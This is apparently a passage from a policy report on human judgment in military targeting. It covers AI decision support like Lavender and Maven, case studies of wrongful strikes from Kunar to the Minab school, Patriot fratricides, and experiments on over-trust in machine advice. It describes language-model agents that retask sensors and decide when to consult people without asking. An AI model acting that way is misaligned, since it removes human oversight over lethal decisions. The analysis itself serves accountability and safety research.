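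States could lift the moratorium once they had rules and guarantees in place. They would have to exclude unreliable data and data gathered in breach of human rights. Systems would have to be predictable and explainable, and people would have to be able to trace how each output was produced. Recommendations could not come faster or in greater numbers than users can think through.

One reason for the proposal is that armed forces are fielding these systems before anyone can test them reliably, and data from one war may be a poor guide to the next. Another is that users often cannot tell when an output is unreliable. Human Rights Watch cites the 20-second checks of Lavender's outputs as an example, but it takes that figure from +972 and does not confirm it independently.

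The best argument for regulating the earlier stages is that decisions made there can limit the time left for checking. Which precautions are feasible depends partly on how much time the attackers have. Human Rights Watch argues that a force cannot choose a method that leaves no time for checking and then use the shortage as an excuse. The crew of a ship under missile attack does not choose its deadline, but B. described the air force arriving at five in the morning to bomb all the houses his colleagues had marked. If his account is right, the army set that timetable itself and could have marked fewer houses.

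The wording of the moratorium is less convincing. "Any AI system" could include a program that counts lorries in drone footage, and it is unclear when such a count becomes "the basis" for a decision. Wood and colleagues argue that critics should name the type of system they mean, because a fault in one may not exist in another. For example, facial recognition may confuse two people who look alike, while software that transcribes intercepted calls may flag a harmless local expression as a threat. Wood and colleagues worry most about software that nominates targets, because it lets people delegate the decision about who may die.

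A moratorium limited to software that nominates people or buildings would be easier to apply, but it would miss some errors. As Wood and colleagues acknowledge, a program that only processes intelligence can make the same mistake as one that nominates targets.

### Agents that interpret the commander's goal

Davidovic thinks the next generation of software, known as agents, will leave people with even less to judge. In an agent, a language model plans a task, uses other tools to carry it out, checks the results and continues until the goal is met. Armed forces want agents for data fusion, which means combining reports from many sensors into one picture.

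In one of her examples, a commander believes a hostage is in one of several trucks and asks the system in ordinary language to find out which. An agent could compare glimpses of blue clothing from three cameras and give a probable answer. If the evidence was poor, it could direct another sensor at the trucks without asking anyone. With older systems, staff had to specify in advance what the software should look for.

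According to Davidovic, this moves initiative and interpretation from people to the machine. The agent determines when there is enough evidence and when to consult a person. It breaks the commander's goal into smaller ones and changes them as the situation develops. Because it stores records of earlier cases, it may accept weaker evidence in a setting where similar evidence proved right.

She does not think a human decision at the end solves the problem. She compares it to the decision of a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer held back a video that proved his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's choice of evidence explains why the man was charged. In her view, human judgment over a strike is meaningful only if it helps to explain why the strike happened.

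The comparison shows how much power lies in selecting evidence, but the police officer is a person too. Commanders have always depended on what analysts chose to show them, as with the F-16's compound. An agent differs because nobody can hold it responsible for leaving something out, and its explanation of why it did so may be unreliable. Davidovic also goes too far in suggesting that the commander's intention would no longer explain the outcome. If the order was to find missile launchers, it explains why the force targeted launchers rather than bridges, though it may not explain why the force hit a particular lorry.

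She admits it is unclear how far such uses have gone. She bases her picture of what an agent might do on Lattice, a system from the defence company Anduril that combines data from thousands of sensors, but she knows of no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it. The Pentagon's intentions are clearer. Its AI strategy of January 2026 called for agents in everything from planning campaigns to executing strikes. Days later, its innovation unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

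Davidovic concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use these agents for data fusion and battle management in lethal operations for the foreseeable future, but she considers a ban unrealistic. She warns that requiring human approval where it can have no real effect is "window dressing" that distracts from better safeguards. She prefers new kinds of testing, safeguards that no language model can reinterpret, and limits on how far human judgment may be removed from the result.

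### Objections to separate rules

Defenders of decision support say it can improve checking. Analysts cannot read everything that sensors collect, and Blanchard and Bruun note that filtering software can free them for harder questions. It might also improve estimates of civilian harm by mapping critical infrastructure around a target. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, accepts that machine learning could in theory help analysts judge potential targets much more accurately, though it found no sign that Israel corrected Lavender's model while using it.

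Even B., who described himself as little more than a stamp of approval, defended the system. He trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger do distort judgment, and militaries should take that into account. But software improves checking only if people spend some of the time it saves on the checks, and by the officers' account, the army used that time to attack more people.

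The second objection is that a person still decides. This matters for accountability, because the law places responsibility on people, who cannot transfer it to a program. How well that person can prevent mistakes depends on what they can see. An analyst who can open the file, read the intercepted messages and reject the name may well prevent a wrongful strike, but an officer who only listens for a male voice will approve every civilian man the software has marked by mistake. Experiments on over-trust can help show how often people with better information would reject a bad recommendation.

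Diplomats have a more practical worry about extending the GGE's work beyond weapons, which are its mandate and have been its only subject for years. Blanchard and Bruun warn that if the group took on decision support as well, it would have to either pick out a few tools that closely resemble AWS or cover so many that the talks became superficial or very slow. They describe three options and see a reasonable case for each.

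| Option | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Add decision support to the existing talks on AWS | Diplomats can use a decade of work on how people and machines share targeting tasks | The talks may neglect problems specific to AI, such as data, and a wider agenda could slow them down or make them shallow |
| Start a process for decision support alone | It leaves room for surveillance, human rights and uses beyond targeting | It needs time, money and new expertise, and its rules could contradict those for AWS where one system can serve as both |
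| Take no specific approach and rely on general talks about military AI | States stay flexible and can discuss many uses together | The results will probably be broad principles with few detailed safeguards |

Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider whether they need a dedicated process. Such a process would let the GGE continue its work on weapons while other negotiators dealt with training data, thresholds and the pressure to produce more targets. The risk of stalling the GGE is a good reason to negotiate elsewhere, but it is not a reason to leave software like Lavender unregulated.

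## Where targeting errors arise

If most wrongful strikes result from mistakes made days or years earlier, a rule about the final engagement step may apply too late to prevent them. Armed forces seldom publish enough about their errors for anyone to count them by stage. The public evidence consists mostly of one study of American operations and a few strikes that officials or journalists have examined closely.

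### The CNA study

Larry Lewis had spent years analysing civilian casualties in American wars when he wrote a study of autonomous weapons for the research organisation CNA (2018). He thought many people in the CCW talks saw human control over the trigger pull as a solution to the risks of autonomy, and he compared that belief with what had happened in combat. He relied mainly on earlier reviews of operations in Afghanistan and Iraq, several of which he had written or co-written, along with an army handbook and some press reports.

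According to Lewis, about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification, in which troops attacked people they wrongly took for a threat. Collateral damage from attacks on lawful targets was about as common. Troops also misidentified one another. During major combat in Iraq in 2003, friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 US casualties.

Lewis concludes that requiring a person in the loop for the trigger pull will not remove the risk to civilians. This is hard to dispute, since people decided to fire in these cases. But the figure does not show how many of the mistakes began with the decision to fire. The study counts an error as misidentification whether soldiers misread a gesture seconds before firing or an analyst attached a report to the wrong man weeks earlier. Lewis also does not give the number of incidents or the years behind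 the figure when he presents it.

The figure also reflects the kind of war fought in Afghanistan, where US forces faced people who wore no uniform and often fired in self-defence at what looked like a threat. The Iraqi army of 2003 was easier to recognise because it had uniforms and military vehicles and usually stayed away from civilian areas. In an air campaign against bases and bridges, soldiers make fewer split-second judgments about strangers, and more depends on whether the target list is right.

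### Kunar and Uruzgan

On 15 May 2011, US soldiers at an observation post in Afghanistan's Kunar province saw four people on the next ridge who seemed to be digging and moving rocks. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day for a week, and had used a position near that ridge before. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers assumed they were men. One seemed to be carrying a weapon slung across their back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence.

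An hour later, the district police reported that the attack had killed one girl and wounded four other people. The soldiers had counted only four people in total. The victims were between 6 and 17 years old. They had been cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass.

The error in Kunar arose at the last step. The soldiers formed a false description of the target from what they saw, rather than taking one from a target folder, and the commander accepted it. A rule requiring a person to confirm each target would have made no difference, because people had confirmed this one. Someone who knew that local children cut grass on the ridge might have prevented the attack, but the unit would have needed to learn that beforehand.

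A sniper made a similar mistake in February 2010, after a bomb and gunfire hit an Afghan army vehicle. He shot a man who had climbed out of a ditch holding something that looked like a weapon. Afghan police with the sniper team realised that the dead man was a local farmer. They might have recognised him if anyone had asked them before the shot.

The error in the Uruzgan strike, nine days after the farmer's death, developed much more slowly. A US Special Forces team was waiting for daylight before a search operation when it received intelligence that the enemy was about to attack. The crew of a Predator drone spotted two SUVs driving towards the team, assumed that they carried fighters, and followed them for about three and a half hours. During that time a pickup truck joined the SUVs, the passengers stopped to pray, and the convoy moved away until it was about 12 kilometres from the team.

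Imagery analysts at another site watched the same video but had no direct link to the team on the ground, so their observations went through the Predator crew. According to CNA, the crew often passed on more threatening descriptions than the analysts had given. The analysts reported that children were present, but the ground force, which had to make the decision, never heard about them.

Helicopters then fired Hellfire missiles at the vehicles and rockets at individual people. As people ran from the vehicles, the pilots noticed brightly coloured clothing of the kind Afghan women wear. They stopped firing and radioed that there might be civilians. The strike caused 23 civilian casualties.

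The main failure came before the helicopters fired, while the crew was identifying and tracking the vehicles. There was time to correct it, but the correct information did not reach the people who needed it. Requiring human approval did not help because the person giving it had only the crew's account. Yet the helicopter pilots, who knew the least about the convoy's previous three hours, stopped the attack. They probably saved lives, although they saw the clothing only after the first missiles had hit.

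### The changes of 2009

By then, the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, had tried to make more of its decisions earlier. In 2005, President Hamid Karzai publicly asked for fewer civilian casualties. New rules for approving operations that year, a directive in 2007 and a revised directive in 2008 did not prevent further serious incidents. In May 2009, at least 26 civilians died in an incident at Bala Balouk, by American estimates. General Stanley McChrystal, who took command soon afterwards, believed that such deaths were undermining the whole mission.

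Before an operation, planners under McChrystal paid more attention to the risk to civilians. They might place troops differently, or put snipers in key positions so that a unit in trouble would be less likely to need artillery or bombs. Intelligence staff also gave priority to "pattern of life" analysis, in which they watched an area to learn what its residents normally did. An analyst who knows that farmers irrigate their fields at night is less likely to mistake a man with a shovel for someone burying a bomb.

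ISAF caused fewer civilian casualties over time. Lewis attributes this largely to moving tasks earlier, which left soldiers with fewer decisions to make under pressure. He found no apparent harm to the mission, and he adds in the CNA study that ISAF's own losses did not rise and some operations became more effective.

Comparing the periods before and after 2009 cannot establish that explanation. CNA states that casualties fell but gives no figures, so readers cannot judge how large the fall was or whether it began when the changes did. No similar force continued under the old rules for comparison. If the fighting had moved to emptier districts, or insurgents had switched from ambushes to roadside bombs, ISAF might have harmed fewer civilians without any reform. Commanders also acted after an unusually bad incident, when some improvement was likely anyway.

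ISAF also changed several things at once. Soldiers received new guidance and training, and they knew that their commander cared about civilian deaths. Some may have held fire more often, which would be better control at the final step. The earlier measures also worked partly by helping people make better decisions at that step. A sniper who has been in position since dawn has a better view than a pilot who arrives in the middle of a firefight, and pattern-of-life analysis helps whoever has to interpret what is on the screen. The evidence from ISAF supports better preparation, but it does not show that preparation can replace a person's judgment at the final step.

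The Uruzgan strike took place nine months after Bala Balouk, and the girls in Kunar came under fire two years after it. Lewis accepts that the changes did not eliminate mistakes.

### The embassy in Belgrade

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US Air Force aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The aircraft used JDAMs, the same type of satellite-guided bomb that the F-16 uses in Ekelhof's example, and the bombs hit where the crew had aimed them.

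The coordinates had come from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). According to The New York Times (2026), the agency wrongly believed that the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) describes the intended target as a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. It attributes the mistake to faulty maps and a review process that failed to catch it.

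George Tenet, then the CIA's director, gave the official explanation to a congressional committee that year. "Database maintenance is one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort," he said, but it had suffered because the agency's staff had too much to do. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

The error therefore arose in target development, and validation did not correct it. A diplomat who had visited the embassy might have objected, but the people who approved the strike and the crew who carried it out depended on the same file, as in the case of the F-16 and the compound.

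### The school in Minab

A similar mistake caused far more deaths on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, when Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, put the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

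The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, on land that had once belonged to the base. In March, people who knew the preliminary findings of a US military inquiry told The New York Times that officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had prepared the coordinates from outdated data. They said the data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still labelled the building as a military target. Reuters (2026) reported the same day, citing two sources, that outdated targeting data may have been to blame.

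Recent images would have shown that the building had changed. Satellite images reviewed by the New York Times show that a fence went up between the school and the base some time between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers were gone, the school had three public entrances, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old Defense Intelligence Agency data against newer imagery.

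Later reporting describes several chances to correct the record. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's findings, an analyst noted the changes in 2019 but stored the note in a system separate from the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

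The targeting software also displayed warnings about old records. Aydogan's *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (2026) reports, citing a CNN investigation, that commanders who wanted to move quickly set these warnings aside. Analysts had given priority to mobile and more dangerous targets, so many records of fixed sites were still years out of date. Two of CNN's sources said that commanders had approved the old records for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

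US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing a target list and checking that each entry served the aims of the operation. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the Maven software helped them do much of this work in minutes. The Pentagon employed specialists to look for civilians near proposed targets and suggest less dangerous ways of attacking. But Central Command's team of these specialists had shrunk from ten members to one, and none of them reviewed the Minab site.

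In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, but by September, officials involved in the inquiry were telling Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI had contributed. Both accounts could be right. Maven could have contributed without creating the military label if Central Command staff trusted it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence, as some reportedly did. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company reportedly added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

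These accounts differ on some points. The Washington Post (2026) reported that officials had mistaken the school for an arms depot, which would be a more specific error than failing to remove an old label. According to another report, targeting officials used imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. But images from about 2019 should have shown the football field that commercial satellites photographed in 2018, so the officials' images may have been older than reported or less clear than the commercial ones.

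Outdated data is the best-supported cause, since several news organisations heard about it from people close to the inquiry. The claim about trust in Maven is less widely supported and comes mainly from Bloomberg's sources. Nearly all these people spoke anonymously, and nobody outside the government can compare their accounts with the inquiry's report. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, defence officials intended in October to withhold the report until at least after the US elections.

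The false description originated in target development, and staff missed several chances to correct it before the missiles were launched. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows that the United States did not take all feasible precautions. Outdated target data was already a familiar problem. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

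A final human check before launch would probably have failed if the person making it had only the coordinates and the label. With a clear live picture, that person might have recognised a school at once. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there at the time, according to Just Security. The attacking force may not have been able to keep a drone over every target on the first day of a war against a country with air defences, but it could still have looked at a recent satellite photograph. An up-to-date picture could have prevented the attack whether an analyst saw it a week earlier or an officer saw it just before launch.

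### What a last look can catch

The people who fire sometimes notice signs that a target is friendly but then receive incorrect information. On 28 March 2003, the pilots of two American A-10 attack aircraft saw a column of vehicles near Basra in Iraq. They noticed something orange and wondered whether it was one of the panels that friendly forces used to identify themselves. They asked their controller, who replied that there were no friendly forces nearby. The pilots decided that the orange objects were rockets, which they had been expecting to find, and attacked, killing one British soldier and wounding four.

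The pilots would have satisfied a rule requiring a last look, and they looked carefully enough to ask whether the target was friendly. They reached the wrong answer because the controller had a false picture of the battlefield. Better tracking of British units would have helped, and so would a rule that pilots hold fire while they can see an unexplained sign of friendly forces.

The two kinds of failure also combined over northern Iraq in 1994, when American F-15 pilots patrolling a no-fly zone mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on an American radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the colleague on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighters did not know this. Technology and Society notes that one official investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the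 shoot-down. The pilots made the last and most obvious error, but a brief exchange between the two controllers could have prevented it.

Longer observation does not guarantee a better result. An earlier study that Lewis cites in the CNA paper found that drones in Afghanistan had ten times the rate of civilian casualty incidents of crewed aircraft, even though drones carry good cameras and relatively small weapons, and their crews can watch a target for hours. The researchers blamed complicated chains of command and poor exchange of information, as in Uruzgan. Lewis says the result was specific to that time and setting, and some of the difference may have come from the kinds of mission each aircraft flew. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a good view at the last step is enough. US officials said a drone strike in Kabul had destroyed a car full of explosives, but The New York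 Times later found that it had killed ten members of one family.

Where the decisive mistake occurs depends largely on the type of target. Technology and Society argues that for a fixed target, the most meaningful control probably comes when a senior official gives final approval, after a team has had days or weeks to study it. Belgrade and Minab fit that view, though approval is only as good as the information behind it. When a possible target suddenly appears or moves, as in Kunar or over northern Iraq, there is no old record to correct, and much depends on how the people present interpret what they see. Some weapons aimed at fixed sites send back pictures until impact, so a pilot may have a few seconds to steer a bomb away from the wrong building after everyone else has missed the error.

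Casualty studies omit strikes that were prevented. If a pilot sees a bus at the target's gate and turns back, or a validation board discovers that a supposed barracks is a clinic, there are no victims for an investigator to count. Researchers can therefore use civilian death counts to learn where checks failed, but not how often each check succeeded, so they cannot tell whether the final check before a strike prevents more wrongful strikes than the earlier reviews. To find out, they would need records of rejected targets and aborted attacks, including the reason for each decision.

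## How much judgment people exercise at the last step

Human approval is not a safeguard if the person giving it has no time to think, sees only what the machine shows, or cannot refuse. Because there are no records of prevented strikes, the evidence on how people behave in that position comes from accidents with air-defence weapons and from experiments in which a machine advises people on what to shoot.

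### The Patriot and the F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18 fighters were returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad. Their route crossed the Karbala Gap in central Iraq, where a Patriot battalion was guarding advancing US troops against a threatened chemical attack. An E-3 early-warning aircraft tracked both fighters and reported them as friendly. According to CNA, the Patriot system tracked them too, but it did not match its tracks to the E-3's and listed the fighters as unknown.

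The system then classified the leading fighter as a ballistic missile heading for the area the battalion was defending. The operator had not been following the available information about the aircraft and did not examine the track data at this point either. They ordered the firing units to switch to operate mode, and a few seconds later the system automatically engaged the fighter, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

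The order had this effect because of a safeguard that commanders had introduced only days before. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes it in *Patriot Wars*. In late March, a Patriot had shot down a British Tornado, killing its two crew members. Units then kept their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second check before any launch.

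When the missile warning appeared, the tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes that the director only wanted to prepare and had not yet decided to fire. But the director either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the first launcher to become ready would fire without a further order.

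Accounts differ on what the radar had detected. CNA writes that the system misclassified the aircraft itself. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false missile track. The interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18 instead. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which reports the official summary of the inquiry, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the fighter for a missile, and the centre deliberately ordered the launch of two missiles.

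According to the summary, each report made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". But they all used the same type of radar and software, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. The E-3 crew, who had a separate source of information, had the right answer.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there was enough evidence to stop the engagement even after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight, since the crew had done what the Army trained it to do. Central Command took no disciplinary action. CNA lists several earlier chances to prevent the accident. Planners could have put the batteries elsewhere or set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and the E-3 crew could have done more to build a shared picture with the batteries. Any of these might have saved White without requiring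 a better decision in the last few seconds, though a look at the track data might also have saved him.

### What research on Patriot crews found

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else flies there, and its designers could accept a high risk of mistakes in a nuclear war. Patriot works much lower, among friendly and civilian aircraft. Hawley describes its software as brittle, meaning it handles unusual or ambiguous situations badly. Automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement.

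After the shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at watching a system that almost always works and then stepping in at once when it fails. Long periods without a fault make them complacent. Because they seldom do the work by hand, they also lose skill and take longer to grasp what is happening when something goes wrong.

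Training had made this worse, because before the war the Army had taught crews to trust the system without question. Courses focused on the rote drills people needed to qualify for a crew and gave them little practice with ambiguous cases. In Hawley's view, a highly automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, that operators still changed jobs before they became proficient, and that similar errors recurred in tests whenever events did not follow the script.

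Hawley had warned of such accidents in 1992, so he is partly defending his own record. He also gives no error rates for crews. He counts 11 engagements in the 2003 war, two of which hit friendly aircraft, but that is too few to estimate how often a crew would miss a false alarm. His account is better evidence of how the mistake happens than of how often it happens.

People can also cause deaths by distrusting a system that is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. More recently, New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* describes how a US Navy ship shot down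 an American fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024 after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, though both people on board ejected safely.

### Changing a decision to kill

Experiments can show how people would have decided without the machine, which accidents cannot. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked volunteers to play the part of a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

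After participants answered, a robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them beforehand that mistakes could kill children. The robot told them it could be wrong, but nobody told them its advice was random.

| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
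| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online group did worse than chance, as one would expect if people who are usually right often give in to a partner that contradicts them at random. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed their answers in 67.9 per cent of cases when a humanoid robot disagreed and in 65.1 per cent when a plain machine disagreed through a text box.

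Deferring was more reasonable than it appears from these figures. Participants had only a brief memory to rely on, and their average confidence in their first answers was about 55 out of 100. Those who kept their first answers had been more confident in them. The online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and they could not discover their mistake because nobody told them which answers were right. A military analyst can usually replay the video or ask for another source. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real targeting procedures and call for tests on people with relevant training.

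The experiment does show that people asked to approve a decision tend to defer to the machine when they have almost no evidence of their own. It also casts some doubt on a common remedy, which Holbrook and colleagues themselves suggest, of making people think for a while before they see the machine's advice. Extra time is of little use to people who have nothing to examine. Participants could take as long as they liked over their first answer and had to commit to it before the robot spoke, but most still deferred to it.

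### Cadets and civilians

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn ran a larger experiment with a task that people could check for themselves. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the image obscured. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an algorithm and could keep or change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

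The tendency to over-rely on the algorithm was strongest among people who knew a little about AI and weaker among those who knew more. This resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared their answers with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had been to university. The cadets changed their answers about half as often, in 6.5 per cent of cases compared with 11.6 per cent. The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14 and 23 per cent, but the cadets' rate is still lower. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser (8.5 per cent) as for an untested one (4.6 per cent), and whether the adviser was a person or a program made little difference.

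Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may help, though they say they cannot prove it. But the cadets were also better at the task. In the practice rounds, they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. Someone who recognises the aircraft has less reason to take advice from anyone, so the cadets' lower rate may reflect skill more than resistance to machines. The two surveys were also three years apart, and many people began using AI tools in that time.

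The cadets' attention to testing was sensible and is encouraging, but the "extensively tested" label misled them. The suggestions were right or wrong at random, so the adviser with that label was no more reliable than the other. In real operations, an officer who trusts software because of its test record depends on the people who ran the tests, and on whether they tested it in conditions like those of the current war.

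People seem warier when a machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study published in 2025, participants considered military dilemmas with a human or a robot adviser. Several doubted that a program could understand ethics, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody in the robot group reported following its advice blindly. But people may not notice that advice has influenced them, and operators usually ask software factual questions, such as whether a vehicle is a missile launcher, rather than moral ones.

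None of these percentages can be used as an estimate of a trained crew's error rate. Crews know their equipment and can consult others, which should make them better at catching mistakes. But they also work long shifts with systems that are nearly always right, whereas the machines in both experiments gave random advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people make more over-trust errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. A short experiment with unreliable advice may therefore understate the risk of over-trust. Training could reduce or increase that risk, since West Point teaches cadets to use AI critically, while the Army taught Patriot crews not to question the system.

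### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The Patriot director had final authority over the engagement but made little use of it. With some of the drones flown in Ukraine, a person makes a real choice of target but cannot change it afterward.

The pilot of a small attack drone steers by live video. Near the target, the drone flies low enough for hills and buildings to block the signal, and enemy jamming is often strongest there, so many drones lose contact in the last few hundred metres. Terminal guidance is software that takes over for this stretch. The pilot finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen, and the software follows the marked shape from one video frame to the next and steers towards it. If the link fails, the drone keeps flying towards the vehicle and nobody can stop the attack remotely.

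Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) considers lost communications the strongest operational argument for autonomy, because a drone that needs a link to act is useless once that link is jammed. ARI adds that losing the link also cuts off the person who might have stopped a mistake.

Public evidence on performance is thin. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. Her estimate did not come from a controlled trial, and jamming, weather and pilots' skill vary a great deal along the front. The technology has spread beyond trials. In July 2025 the software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract.

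A hit rate measures how often drones reach the target the pilot marked, whether or not the pilot chose correctly. Better guidance therefore also makes a wrong choice more likely to kill someone. If a pilot mistakes a civilian van for a military one, a drone with a 15 per cent chance of hitting will probably miss it, while one with a 75 per cent chance will probably hit it.

The pilot still makes a much more specific choice than someone who launches a munition that searches for its own target. The pilot has just seen the specific vehicle and where it is. At 90 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 20 seconds, which leaves little time for the situation to change. But in that time a soldier could surrender, or the software could lose the vehicle behind smoke and lock on to a similar one.

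The pilot also gives up the best view of the target. A shape that looks like a gun crew from 500 metres may turn out from 50 metres to be a family with luggage, and a pilot with a working link could then steer away. Both armies also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, so pilots can sometimes keep control under jamming instead of handing over to software. But a cable can snag or break, and its weight reduces what the drone can carry.

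### What a better check is worth

An invented example helps to compare a better final check with better target selection. Suppose that software and analysts send a headquarters 100 proposed targets, and a share e of them are wrong. An officer reviews every proposal and catches a share c of the wrong ones. The share of all proposals that are wrong and still get through is:

e × (1 − c)

If e is 10 per cent and c is 20 per cent, ten of the 100 proposals are wrong. The officer catches two, and eight go ahead. The headquarters could improve this result in two ways:

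- Halve e. Better intelligence reduces the wrong proposals from ten to five. The officer still catches a fifth of them, and four get through.
- Triple c. The ten wrong proposals remain, but the officer now catches six of them, and again four get through.

The formula alone does not determine which end of the process is better to improve. That depends on the resources each improvement requires and whether it is possible. Effort alone may not be enough to triple c, because the officer has no way to detect some errors. Suppose five of the ten wrong proposals come from an outdated database, and the officer has only that database to check them against. Even a perfect reviewer would then catch at most the other five, so c could not exceed 50 per cent. To reach 60 per cent, the headquarters would have to give the officer another source, such as recent imagery.

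The two shares also affect each other. If analysts halve the errors, the officer sees fewer of them and may grow complacent, as the research on accurate automation suggests. In the worst case, the officer stops checking, c falls to zero and five wrong targets get through. That is still fewer than the original eight, but more than would get through if the officer kept checking as before.

Producing more proposals can cancel the improvement. If the headquarters halves e and then uses the same software to produce 300 proposals instead of 100, 15 will be wrong. With c unchanged, 12 of those get through, compared with eight before. A commander who looked only at the error rate, which fell by half, would miss the 50 percent increase in wrongful strikes.

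The formula leaves out good targets that the officer rejects. An officer who refuses everything has a c of 100 per cent, but an air-defence crew that did the same would let every missile through. Anyone judging a final check therefore also needs to know how often it blocks lawful and necessary attacks.

### What makes an approval real

Four conditions largely determine how many errors a person at the last step can catch:

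- Time. The person needs long enough to look at the evidence, ask a question and hear the answer.
- Independent information. At least one source must be able to contradict the system that proposed the target.
- Authority to refuse. The person must be able to say no or wait, without having to prove that the machine is wrong and without being punished for it.
- A limited workload. The number of targets must leave the necessary time for each one, including at the end of a shift.

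ARI wants the US Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. Five seconds could prevent a purely reflexive response, but nobody could establish in that time who is inside a truck. Participants in the aircraft experiments had seven or ten seconds just to compare a few features with a guide, and many of the civilians did badly even without a time limit. A fixed minimum could also come to be treated as sufficient. Even the 20 seconds reported for Lavender, a figure that Kahn and colleagues think is probably wrong, is four times the proposed minimum.

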